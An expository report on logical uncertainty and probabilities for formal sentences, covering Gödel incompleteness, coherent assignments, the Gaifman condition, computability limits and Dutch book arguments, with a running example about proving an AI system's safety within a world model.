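# Assigning probabilities to logical statements for provably safe AI

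## Formal statements and what probability adds to proof

Mathematicians and computer scientists can write a statement in a language so exact that a computer can check a proof of it line by line. A proof settles the statement for good, but many statements have no known proof or disproof, and some can't be proved or disproved from the accepted axioms. Assigning a probability to such a statement means giving a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true, or for how strongly a reasoner should believe it, which are different things. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to Bernoulli, who laid the foundations of statistics, and to George Boole, who wanted to unify logic and probability in the 1850s. It now also matters to researchers who want AI systems with mathematical proofs of safety.

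### Sentences, proofs and models

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. The language determines which strings of symbols count as formulas. A sentence is a formula that makes a complete statement, with no variable left open. "x is greater than 3" is a formula but not a sentence, because its truth depends on x, while "some number is greater than 3" is a sentence. Axioms are the sentences from which reasoning starts, and the rules determine which steps are allowed. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, and the last line of a proof is a theorem.

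The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a system of axioms and rules is formal when a mechanical procedure can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof, but it may not be able to find one.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, addition and multiplication, a mark ′ for "the next number after", and the usual logical vocabulary ("not", "and", "or", "every", "some"). The number 1 is written 0′, and 2 is written 0′′. Two of the axioms, x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, govern addition. They are enough to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, since 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ = 0′′.

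Most of the system's strength comes from induction, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Peano Arithmetic* presents as the formal version of a familiar way of reasoning about numbers. If 0 has some property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. For instance, every number is even or odd, because 0 is even and adding 1 turns even into odd and odd into even. Peano arithmetic has one induction axiom for every property its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a program can check whether any given sentence is one of them.

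A model of a set of axioms is a mathematical structure in which all of them are true. The ordinary natural numbers are the standard model of Peano arithmetic, and when mathematicians call an arithmetical sentence true without qualification, they mean true in that model. Peano arithmetic also has non-standard models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus extra elements larger than every ordinary number. A sentence has a proof from the axioms exactly when it is true in every model, so a sentence that is true in some models and false in others has neither a proof nor a disproof.

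### Sentences about programs

Peano arithmetic is only about numbers, but programs can be encoded as numbers. A run of a program is a finite list of memory states, each of which follows from the one before by a fixed rule, and number theory provides a way to encode such a list as a single number. "Program f, given input n, outputs y" then becomes the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a run that starts from n, obeys the rules of f at every step and ends with y." If f always stops, this sentence has a proof exactly when f outputs y given n, and the record of the run supplies that proof.

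Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* that a sentence about a program only needs to include the program's definition, so it can be written without running the program. A sentence of a few lines can therefore describe a computation that no physical machine could finish.

The digit sentence, "the 10^(10^10)th decimal digit of pi is 7", is of this kind and is the first of two examples used throughout this report. A short program that computes the digits of pi in order would eventually reach that digit, so Peano arithmetic can prove either the digit sentence or its negation. But the program would need at least 10^(10^10) steps, a number written as 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody will find the answer this way.

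### What no proof will settle

Some sentences stay open for a reason that has nothing to do with time. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form it has had since the 1930s, is that any consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic in it leaves some sentence of its own language with neither a proof nor a disproof. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.)

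Gödel showed how to construct such a sentence. Proofs, like program runs, can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can express "no number codes a proof of a given sentence". Gödel used this to construct a sentence G that is provably equivalent, within the system, to "no number codes a proof of G". If the system had a proof of G, some number would code that proof, and a mechanical check would confirm it. The system would then also have a proof that such a number exists, which amounts to a proof of the negation of G. A consistent system cannot have both proofs, so it has no proof of G. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser altered the sentence so that consistency alone also rules out a proof of its negation.

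If the system is consistent, no ordinary number codes a proof of G, so G is true in the standard model. G is false in some non-standard models, where one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of G".

Adding G to the system as a new axiom gives G a one-line proof, so the theorem does not establish that some truths are beyond all proof, a reading that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a common misunderstanding. The enlarged system still has an undecided sentence of its own, and so does every further enlargement whose axioms a computer can still recognise.

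### Why the usual rules of probability demand too much

Proof sorts sentences into proved, refuted and neither, but it doesn't rank those in the last group by how likely they are to be true. Mathematicians rank them anyway. Garrabrant and colleagues write that after Zhang's 2014 proof of a bound on the gaps between primes, mathematicians were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, even though Zhang had not proved it. Probability theory seems like the place to find out how much their credence should have risen.

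Its rules carry over to sentences easily. Write P(A) for the probability of the sentence A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three requirements for a simple logical language, and they have the same form for richer ones:

- P(A) is never negative.
- P(A) = 1 if A is true as a matter of logic alone, like "it is raining or it is not raining".
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if logic rules out that A and B are both true.

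It follows easily that logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. Now suppose that A implies B.

1. B is equivalent to "A, or else B without A".
2. Those two alternatives exclude each other, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).
3. The last term is at least 0, so P(A) ≤ P(B).

If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. This rule is undemanding for dice and weather but very demanding for mathematics. Take any theorem B and let A be the conjunction of the axioms used in its proof. A implies B, so a reasoner who gives the axioms probability 1 must also give B probability 1, however long the proof is. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) includes this result in its definition of coherent assignments. For a theory such as Peano arithmetic, these assignments give every theorem probability 1, and when the axioms prove that two sentences can't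 both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

The rules require logical omniscience, which means already knowing every logical consequence of what one believes. No person or computer has it. Either the digit sentence or its negation is a theorem, so a coherent assignment must give the sentence probability 1 or 0. It cannot give one in ten, the answer most people would give. If the digit is 7, a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

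I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950. It has lasted partly because the standard defence of the rules is a betting argument, which holds that someone whose credences break them will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Ellery Eells observed in 1990 that the argument requires too much, because a bookmaker can exploit a customer by knowing just one logical fact that the customer doesn't. Suppose a customer will buy or sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. A bookmaker who somehow knew the digit could gain ninety cents without risk by buying the ticket if the digit is 7, or ten cents by selling it if not. This shows that the customer has not done an impossible calculation, which is hard to see as a fault in their reasoning.

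Probability theory developed to handle a different kind of ignorance. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose program we know but whose output we have not seen. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not watch, and no amount of thinking will reveal how the coin fell. Or we might be unsure because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and we have not done the calculation. Here there is nothing to observe, and thinking alone can and should change our minds. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty, and the rules above do not allow for it.

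### Three questions about a probability

The question "What is the probability of this formal statement?" can mean at least three things, and an answer to one may be useless for the others.

Probabilities can also be assigned to sentences that the axioms never settle, such as the Gödel sentence G for Peano arithmetic. A coherent assignment may give G probability 0.3 and its negation 0.7, or the reverse, and no theorem of Peano arithmetic will contradict either choice. Such an assignment amounts to spreading weight over the different models of the axioms. *Inductive Coherence* describes a coherent assignment as the state of someone who has thought forever and has proved or refuted everything that can be proved or refuted. The remaining uncertainty is about what the axioms leave open, so a faster computer would not reduce it.

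The question can also be about the credence that a bounded reasoner, one with limited computing time, has in a sentence that the axioms do settle. The sentence about a digit of pi is a pure case of this. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that if there is no efficient way to predict far-off digits, a good reasoner should give about 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" when n is large. They would distrust anyone who felt almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit is a 9.

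Some of the ordinary rules of probability still apply in this case. There are ten sentences of the form "the digit is d", one for each d from 0 to 9, and a short proof shows that exactly one of them is true. A bounded reasoner can find that proof, so it has good grounds to make its ten credences sum to 1 even if it cannot compute the digit. But it cannot be required to have credences that already reflect proofs it has no time to find. The hard part is replacing this requirement, because a rule that sets credences only once a proof is found gives no guidance before then.

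The remaining possibility is that the statement itself contains a probability. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes probabilities inside sentences from probabilities outside them. The sentence "The coin has head probability 1/2" contains a probability that describes the coin. The sentence is either true or false, and someone who doubts it can assign it a second probability, such as 0.9, to express how confident they are that the coin is fair.

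The second recurring example is built to keep them apart: "in world model M, policy K reaches an unsafe state within a year with probability below one in a million". Call it the safety sentence. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions. (A world model is not a model in the logician's sense, a structure in which some axioms are true.)

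Suppose M advances in steps of one hour, and under policy K the chance of entering an unsafe state is at most one in ten billion at each step. The chance of at least one failure in a year cannot exceed the sum of the 8,760 hourly chances, which is at most 8,760 divided by ten billion, or about 0.88 in a million. So the safety sentence is true, and this argument is easy to turn into a formal proof. The probability in the sentence is a property of M and, like a digit of pi, a mathematical object.

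If M had finitely many states but far too many for any computer to go through, the probability inside the safety sentence would be just as definite, but proving the sentence might be infeasible, as with the digit sentence. A bounded reasoner might then give the safety sentence a credence of 0.9. This would be the probability that the sentence is true, which is separate from the one in a million inside it.

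Both numbers describe only the model M, not the real machine. Suppose the real machine has a sensor that ices over in winter, which M leaves out, and the true hourly chance of failure is one in a hundred million. The yearly chance is then about 88 in a million, nearly ninety times the proven limit. The proof is still valid, because it only covers M. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians to the field, gives the everyday example of a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address.

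The definition of "unsafe state" can also be wrong. Levine gives an example in which an automated tool returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. Similarly, a definition of "unsafe" that omits some kind of harm would make the safety sentence weaker than intended. "M describes the machine's surroundings accurately" is an ordinary-language claim, meaning an English statement for which no formal rules determine when it is true. A proof of the safety sentence does not support this claim.

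Designers of provably safe AI meet both difficulties. Some of the proofs they need will not be found in time, so a decision about whether to run the system may have to rest on a credence instead. The premises are also uncertain, and a proof cannot remove that uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that in any valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) is at most the sum of the uncertainties of the premises, and can equal that sum. For example, someone may have a flawless proof of the safety sentence but a 3% doubt that M is accurate enough and a 2% doubt that its definition of "unsafe" covers the harms that matter. They may then be left with a 5% doubt that the real system meets its one-in-a-million limit.

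## Probabilities as weights on models, and why they cannot be computed

A standard way to construct a coherent assignment is to divide a total weight of 1 among the different ways things could be if the axioms are true. The probability of a sentence is then the combined weight of the cases where it is true. This method works for any consistent axioms, but once the language includes arithmetic, no program can compute the resulting probabilities.

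### A case small enough to write out

A language with only two basic sentences, A and B, has four cases, since each sentence is either true or false. *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (Bacchus, 1988) gives weight 0.5 to the case where both are true, 0.1 to only A, 0.2 to only B and 0.2 to neither. "A or B" is true in the first three cases, so its probability is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8.

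Adding the axiom "A implies B" rules out A without B, and the three remaining weights total 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 makes the total 1 again.

| Case | Weight before the axiom | Weight after it |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 5/9 |
| A without B | 0.1 | 0 |
| B without A | 0.2 | 2/9 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 2/9 |

A now has probability 5/9 and B has 7/9. B must be at least as probable as A, because B is true in every remaining case where A is true.

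Suppose a reasoner then learns that B is true. Only two cases are left, and A is true in one of them. The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B's weight that falls on A, which is 5/9 divided by 7/9, or 5/7. Learning B raises the probability of A from about 0.56 to about 0.71.

If the axiom is itself uncertain, Hutter and colleagues choose the assignment that gives it the stated probability and departs least from the old weights. They measure the departure by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For someone who is 95% sure that A implies B, the three cases that fit the axiom share 0.95 in their old proportions, and A without B gets 0.05. B then has probability 0.95 × 7/9, or about 0.74. For someone who is completely sure, the rule gives the weights in the table.

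### From four cases to infinitely many

For Peano arithmetic the cases are its models, and there are infinitely many. Many of these agree on every sentence of the language and count as one case when assigning probabilities, so a case amounts to a complete list of the sentences that are true in it. The list is consistent, includes the axioms, and contains either the sentence or its negation for every sentence of the language. Logicians call it a complete consistent extension of the axioms. Garrabrant, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a coherent assignment as a probability distribution over these lists. Equivalently, an assignment is coherent if the probabilities of several sentences sum to 1 whenever the axioms prove that exactly one of them is true.

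Nobody can write down infinitely many weights one at a time, but Hutter and colleagues describe how to distribute them with a branching tree:

1. Put all the sentences of the language in order: A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.
2. Start with a weight of 1 and split it between A₁ and not-A₁.
3. Split the weight on each of those branches between A₂ and not-A₂, then continue with A₃, and so on without end.
4. Whenever the sentences along a branch contradict the axioms, give that branch weight 0.

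The probability of A₃ is then the total weight of the branches that include A₃. Every way of splitting the weights that follows these steps gives a coherent assignment, and every coherent assignment arises this way. An infinite path down the tree that never contradicts the axioms is a complete consistent extension of them.

No weight gets lost in the infinite part of the tree. By the compactness theorem of logic, any set of sentences that has no model has a finite subset that already has none. A path that contradicts the axioms therefore does so after finitely many steps, and step 4 cuts its weight to 0 there. Probability theory usually needs a separate rule for infinite sums, but here compactness makes that rule follow from the addition rule for two incompatible sentences.

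The four steps are a definition, not an algorithm, because no program can always tell whether a branch contradicts the axioms. Most of the problems later in this section result from this limit.

Work on this construction goes back to at least 1955, when Łoś wrote about probabilities on sentences and cited earlier work. Haim Gaifman developed the theory in 1964 for first-order logic, where "every" and "some" range over individual objects such as numbers. Peano arithmetic uses this kind of logic. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss extended the theory in 1966 to logics with infinitely long sentences. Hutter and colleagues extended it to higher-order logic, where "every" and "some" can also range over properties and functions. Higher-order logic is closer to how mathematicians usually write.

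Coherence leaves the choice of weights almost entirely open. Putting all the weight on a single model gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, and conditioning on evidence can never raise a probability of 0. To avoid this, Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a model, pick one model for each, and give the ith model weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. These weights sum to 1, and every sentence that has a model gets a positive probability. Gaifman and Marc Snir called such assignments non-dogmatic.

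### Learning general laws from instances

Even a non-dogmatic assignment can fail to learn. Someone who has seen a great many ravens, all of them black, should become more and more confident that all ravens are black. Gaifman's 1964 paper contains a condition that makes this happen. For any property F, the Gaifman condition requires that

P(some number has F) = the limit, as n grows, of P(F(0) or F(1) or … or F(n)).

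Applied to the negation of F, the condition requires P(every number has F) to be the limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n grows. A general law therefore can't be less probable than all its instances taken together.

To see how this helps, number the ravens and suppose that the law "all ravens are black" starts with probability 0.1. The law implies each of its instances, so

P(law | first n ravens are black) = P(law) / P(first n ravens are black).

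Under the Gaifman condition, the denominator falls to 0.1 as n grows, so the fraction rises to 1. Without the condition, the denominator might only fall to 0.25, and then no number of black ravens could raise the law's probability above 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. The extra 0.15 in the denominator would be the weight on models where every numbered raven is black but the law is false because some unnumbered raven is not.

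Logic allows this, though it sounds absurd for ravens. Hutter and colleagues describe a structure that contains the ordinary numbers and a chain of extra elements, and a property that holds for every element except one of the extra ones. An assignment that puts all its weight on this structure gives every numbered instance probability 1 and the general law probability 0.

Hutter and colleagues also prove that the probability of a law given its first n instances tends to 1 if and only if the law satisfies the Gaifman condition and starts with a positive probability. It is easy to give a law probability 0 by accident. If someone treats each raven's colour as an independent fair coin toss, the chance that the first n ravens are all black is 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0, so the law that all ravens are black has probability 0. After seeing a million black ravens, this person would still give the next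 one a 50% chance of being black, and would be certain that a non-black raven exists. Hutter and colleagues conclude that a good starting assignment has to give weight to general laws directly, even if it is only used to predict single cases.

All of this applies only to laws without exceptions. To express "more than 90% of birds fly", the 90% has to be part of the sentence itself. Bacchus points out that giving "all birds fly" a probability of 0.9 does not express the same claim, because a single bird known to be flightless brings that probability close to 0.

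### Putnam's two demands

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) starts from work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who set out two demands for a theory of learning from evidence. He wanted a language rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and probabilities that are accessible. He thought of such a theory as a design for a "learning machine", and a machine can't use probabilities it can't work out.

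Mercier and colleagues take "rich" to mean that the language includes at least arithmetic. Ideally, they want accessible probabilities to be computable, so that a program can take any sentence and desired accuracy, return the sentence's probability to that accuracy, and stop. A much weaker standard is that the probabilities are definable in arithmetic, meaning that an arithmetical formula specifies their values even if no program can compute them. For example, an arithmetical formula can define which programs eventually stop, but no program can decide this in every case. An assignment that isn't even definable is therefore far from being usable by a machine.

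Gaifman and Snir's framework of 1982 is exactly that far away. They started from the language of arithmetic and added symbols for empirical matters, such as "raven n is black". They allowed only models whose numbers are the ordinary ones, so every true sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. The aim was to keep arithmetic in the background as a tool for stating empirical hypotheses. But no assignment of this kind is definable in arithmetic, and the proof that Mercier and colleagues give is short:

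1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic (or, strictly, their code numbers). Such a formula would make it possible to construct a sentence equivalent to its own falsehood.
2. If the assignment were definable, arithmetic could express "the sentence with code number x has probability 1".
3. In this framework a sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true, so the formula in step 2 would pick out the true ones. Tarski's theorem rules that out.

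Gaifman and Snir knew this and answered that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "raven 3 is black and raven 5 is not", fix all the others. They proposed to call an assignment definable if it is definable on those simple sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, so the proposal gives up the rich language the work was meant to handle. The objection seems right to the extent that fixing a value does not provide a way to find it. One could also include arithmetical sentences of limited complexity, but if the probabilities have to be computable, these can only be sentences that quantify only over numbers below a stated bound, such as "some number below n has F".

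A more basic drawback, for anyone who wants probabilities for mathematical statements, is that the framework gives every sentence of arithmetic probability 0 or 1 from the start, including the twin prime conjecture and the sentence about the digits of pi.

### How the Gaifman condition turns probability into truth

The natural remedy is to require probability 1 only for the theorems of Peano arithmetic, not for truths that have no proof. A coherent assignment can then give the Gödel sentence G a probability of 0.3.

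If the assignment must also satisfy the Gaifman condition, P(G) can only be 1. G is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G", and for each ordinary number, Peano arithmetic proves that the number does not code such a proof. Any finite conjunction of these instances therefore has probability 1. The Gaifman condition sets P(G) equal to the limit of these probabilities as more instances are included, which is also 1.

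Mercier and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to every sentence of arithmetic. Their argument sorts sentences by how "every" and "some" alternate in them:

- A Π1 sentence claims that every number passes some test that a program can always finish. An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.
- A Σ1 sentence claims that some number passes such a test, for instance "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". The negation of a Π1 sentence is always Σ1.
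- A Π2 sentence claims that for every number there is another that passes a test together with it. The twin prime conjecture has this form: for every n there is a number p above n such that p and p + 2 are both prime.
- A Σ2 sentence is the negation of a Π2 sentence, and further alternations give Π3, Σ3 and so on.

The proof climbs this ladder:

1. If a Σ1 sentence is true, some number passes the test. The calculation that confirms this is a proof, so the sentence has probability 1. If it is false, a calculation refutes each instance, so "one of the first n numbers passes" has probability 0 for every n, and by the Gaifman condition the whole sentence has probability 0.
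2. Every Π1 sentence is the negation of a Σ1 sentence, so true ones have probability 1 and false ones 0.
3. A Σ2 sentence claims that some number has a Π1 property. By step 2 its instances already have probability 1 if true and 0 if false. If one instance is true, the sentence has probability 1. If none is, every finite stretch of instances has probability 0, and so does the limit.
4. The same reasoning covers Π2, then Σ3, and so on through all of arithmetic.

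The only assignment that satisfies all the requirements gives 1 to every sentence that is true in the standard model and 0 to every other sentence. Tarski's theorem implies that this assignment is not definable. (The addition rule in the printed theorem has a product where it should have a sum, but this error does not affect the proof.)

The extra elements of a non-standard model have no names in the language of arithmetic. The Gaifman condition removes all weight from cases where a law fails only at elements without names, so only the standard model keeps any weight. Mercier and colleagues also show that, conversely, allowing only models in which every element has a name guarantees the Gaifman condition. In such models, "some number has F" is true exactly when at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2), and so on is true, so its weight is the limit of the weights of "F(0) or F(1) or ... or F(n)" as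 n grows.

So a condition that seems like common sense when applied to ravens has a drastic effect in arithmetic. An observer has to wait to see each raven, but calculation settles every instance of a Π1 sentence before any learning starts, and a reasoner who satisfies the condition has in effect already checked infinitely many of them.

### Probabilities that a program can approach but not reach

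Mercier and colleagues show that, without the Gaifman condition, some coherent assignments for Peano arithmetic are limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that converges to the sentence's probability, although it can never compute how close the current guess is.

Their construction adapts an observation that the logician Solomon Feferman made in 1960. The procedure goes through the sentences in order. It accepts A₁ unless the axioms refute it, in which case it accepts the negation of A₁. It applies the same rule to each later sentence, using the axioms together with all earlier choices. This produces a complete consistent extension of the axioms, and assigning probability 1 to every sentence in the extension and 0 to every other sentence is coherent.

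No program can follow these instructions as they stand, because it can never confirm that a refutation doesn't exist. But a program can work by trial and error. It provisionally accepts every sentence, searches longer and longer for refutations, and revises a choice when it finds one, which may mean revising later choices too. The choice for the tenth sentence can change at most 1,023 times, because the program goes through the 1,024 possible combinations of the first ten choices in a fixed order and never returns to one it has left. After the last change, the choice is permanently correct. But there is no way to tell which change is the last, and it may come after any length of time.

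Evidence can't change an assignment that contains only 0s and 1s, so Mercier and colleagues take a weighted average of several. Each is a complete extension built from different starting assumptions about the empirical symbols. The same method works within arithmetic. For example, one extension can start from Peano arithmetic plus G and another from Peano arithmetic plus not-G, with weights 0.7 and 0.3. The mixture is coherent and limit-computable, and it gives G probability 0.7. Its conditional probabilities are also limit-computable, because each is a ratio of two numbers that a program can approach.

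Mercier and colleagues do not think this meets Putnam's demand for accessible probabilities. For finite beings, they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". They reject the comparison with statistical methods whose guarantees also hold only in the long run, because statisticians usually know how fast the error shrinks as the data grow, and no such rate exists here. A program whose guesses never fell would at least support statements like "the probability is at least 0.6", but a limit-computable assignment doesn't provide even such lower bounds.

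The complaint is fair against limit-computability alone, since a program can print nonsense for its first trillion steps and still have the same limit as a better one. Other such programs may still be useful before they converge, and logical inductors, discussed in a later section, are an attempt to make the early guesses good as well.

### Why no program can compute a coherent assignment

An assignment that a program can compute to any requested accuracy would be better. Mercier and colleagues prove that no such assignment exists for Peano arithmetic. They use a leftmost-path construction, which would turn a program for the probabilities into a program that does something Gödel proved impossible.

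Suppose a program could compute a coherent assignment P. The first fork in the tree of sentences has A₁ on the left and not-A₁ on the right.

1. P(A₁) and P(not-A₁) sum to 1, so at least one of them is positive. Compute both to greater and greater accuracy until one of them is definitely above 0, and take that branch. Call the chosen sentence C₁.
2. P(C₁ and A₂) and P(C₁ and not-A₂) sum to P(C₁), which is positive, so again at least one of them is positive. Compute both until one shows itself to be above 0, and take that branch.
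3. Continue in this way for ever. The path contains either A or not-A for each sentence A, and a program can work out which, because every search along the way ends.
4. The path never contradicts the axioms. If its first n sentences did, their conjunction would have probability 0, but the program took only branches with positive probability. For the same reason the path contains every theorem, since the negation of a theorem has probability 0.
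5. The path is therefore a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and a program can decide what is on it.

The sentences on this path, taken as axioms, form a consistent formal system that contains arithmetic and leaves no sentence undecided. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a system, so no program can compute P.

The name "leftmost path" comes from the simplest version, which takes the left branch whenever its weight is positive. A program can't always follow that rule, because if the left branch's weight is exactly 0, the program can't confirm this from approximations, however close they are. It can instead take whichever branch it first finds to have positive weight, which is enough for the proof.

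No algorithm can compute even lower bounds that rise towards each probability. Since P(A) is 1 minus P(not-A), rising lower bounds for not-A give falling upper bounds for A, and the two kinds of bound together would make the assignment computable. The same argument, with upper and lower bounds swapped, rules out computing upper bounds alone.

Mercier and colleagues remark that the result is perhaps not surprising, since no program can decide which sentences are theorems, and an assignment that gives every theorem probability 1 must somehow track which ones are. This explanation skips a step, which the path argument supplies. A coherent assignment may also give probability 1 to sentences that are not theorems, as the all-or-nothing assignments above do, so knowing the probabilities would not by itself reveal which sentences have proofs.

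The result also changes the complaint that coherent reasoners must be logically omniscient. A program could settle the digit sentence given enough time, but no machine can compute what an omniscient reasoner would believe about all of arithmetic, however long it runs. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reasoner is still a useful ideal, as the next section discusses.

Mercier and colleagues suggest giving up some coherence. A reasoner might only have to be certain of B after learning both A and "A implies B", rather than being certain of every theorem. They leave open how to build a computable assignment this way. They also note that physics and statistics need more mathematics than Peano arithmetic can express, and a richer language will probably make accessible probabilities even harder to get.

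### What it costs to believe every true Π1 sentence

The full Gaifman condition cannot be met, but part of it might be worth keeping. One might expect a reasoner that can check any instance of a Π1 sentence to become certain, in the limit, of every true Π1 sentence. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this weaker goal at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that a reasoner that meets this goal and has some plausible coherence properties must assign arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

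A short argument shows why something like this must happen. Suppose a program's guesses converge, and the limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence. Suppose also that the limits obey two mild rules: the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1, and "some number has F" is at least as probable as any single instance of it.

1. Take a false Π2 sentence, "for every n there is an m that passes the test". It fails for some particular n. "No m passes the test for this n" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability is 1.
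2. "For some n, no m passes the test" is then also certain. This is the negation of the Π2 sentence, which must have probability 0. So every false Π2 sentence has probability 0.
3. Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence had a probability of at least 0.01. A program could then sort true Π2 sentences from false ones by answering "true" whenever the current guess is above 0.005 and "false" otherwise. It might change its answer many times, but it would always end up at the right one.
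4. Computability theory rules out such a program. Even with unlimited changes of mind, no program can sort all the Π2 sentences correctly. So some true Π2 sentence has a probability below 0.01, and the same argument works for any other threshold above 0.

A reasoner of this kind would become certain of Goldbach's conjecture if it is true. But it would end up almost certain that some other truths, of the same form as the twin prime conjecture, are false, and it would have no general way to tell which ones.

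Garrabrant and colleagues state that no assignment can at once be computable in the limit, fully coherent in the limit, and certain of every true Π1 sentence. They also credit Sawin and Demski with the result that no computable approximation exists for the assignment Hutter and colleagues recommend as a starting point, which is non-dogmatic and satisfies the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues call the learning agent they sketch "fictitious" because many of its steps are incomputable.

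The desired properties cannot all be kept, so Garrabrant and colleagues gave up certainty about true Π1 sentences. A reasoner built that way may assign probability 0.9 to a true general law forever, however many instances it checks. This is a weakness, but a milder one than being nearly certain that a true sentence is false.

The table lists the combinations for a language that contains arithmetic. "Non-dogmatic" here means giving positive probability to every sentence consistent with the axioms.

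| Requirements | Can one assignment meet them all? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent, non-dogmatic | Yes | Put some weight on a model of each sentence that has one |
| Coherent, Gaifman condition | Yes, but only the one that equals truth in the standard model | The instances fix every sentence, one level of the ladder at a time |
| Coherent, Gaifman condition, definable in arithmetic | No | It would define truth, against Tarski's theorem |
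| Coherent, Gaifman condition, non-dogmatic | No | The Gaifman condition gives not-G probability 0, although not-G is consistent with the axioms |
| Coherent, limit-computable | Yes | Accept sentences provisionally and revise when a refutation turns up |
| Coherent, non-dogmatic, limit-computable | Yes | Logical inductors approach such an assignment |
| Coherent, computable | No | Following positive branches would yield a complete system, against Gödel's theorem |
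| Coherent, limit-computable, certain of every true Π1 sentence | No | Garrabrant and colleagues list these as incompatible |
| Computable, not coherent | Yes | Giving every sentence 1/2 qualifies, so the difficulty is to keep enough logic to be useful |

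## What the probability of a statement means, in formal and in ordinary language

One objection to giving the digit sentence a probability of 0.1 is that mathematical truths are necessary. The digits of pi could not have been different, unlike the result of a football match, so the sentence is either necessarily true or necessarily false. On this view, its probability is 1 or 0, even if nobody knows which.

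The objection is correct for chance, the kind of probability that a coin or a radioactive atom has. Credence works differently, even for coins. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, recall Émile Borel's point that it makes sense to be uncertain how a coin has landed after the toss, as long as nobody has looked. The chance of heads is by then either 0 or 1, but the sensible credence is still one half. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the coin could have landed the other way, whereas the digit could not have been different. The remaining dispute is whether a reasoner should spread credence over the ways things could have been, or over every possibility the reasoner has not yet worked out to be false.

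Even the textbook axioms don't settle which statements must have probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists three versions of the rule. The weakest covers only tautologies, which a truth table can confirm, the next covers all logical truths, and the strongest covers all necessary truths. Suppose the digit is 7. The strongest version gives the digit sentence probability 1. The middle version gives probability 1 to "if the axioms of arithmetic hold, the digit is 7", and the weakest doesn't fix the probability of either sentence.

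### Credence as a price

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s connected credence with betting. On their account, a person's credence in a statement is the price they think fair for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. In Alan Hájek's example, a ticket that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads is worth 50 cents to someone whose credence in heads is 1/2.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at a person's own prices, that together guarantee the person a loss. The betting argument in the first section relies on this threat. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a credence of 0.51 in a statement S and 0.51 in not-S. They will pay $1.02 for a pair of tickets, one paying a dollar if S is true and the other paying a dollar if S is false, so they lose two cents whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a person's prices rule out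 every Dutch book exactly when they obey the rules of probability. Ramsey mentioned the danger only in passing, according to *Dutch Book Arguments* (Vineberg, 2016), and philosophers still argue about what he meant to show by it.

Defining probability as a betting price suits mathematical statements because the definition doesn't depend on repeated trials. De Finetti wanted probabilities for events that happen only once, and Hosni and Landes give the outcome of one's own wedding as an example. Similarly, pi has only one 10^(10^10)th digit.

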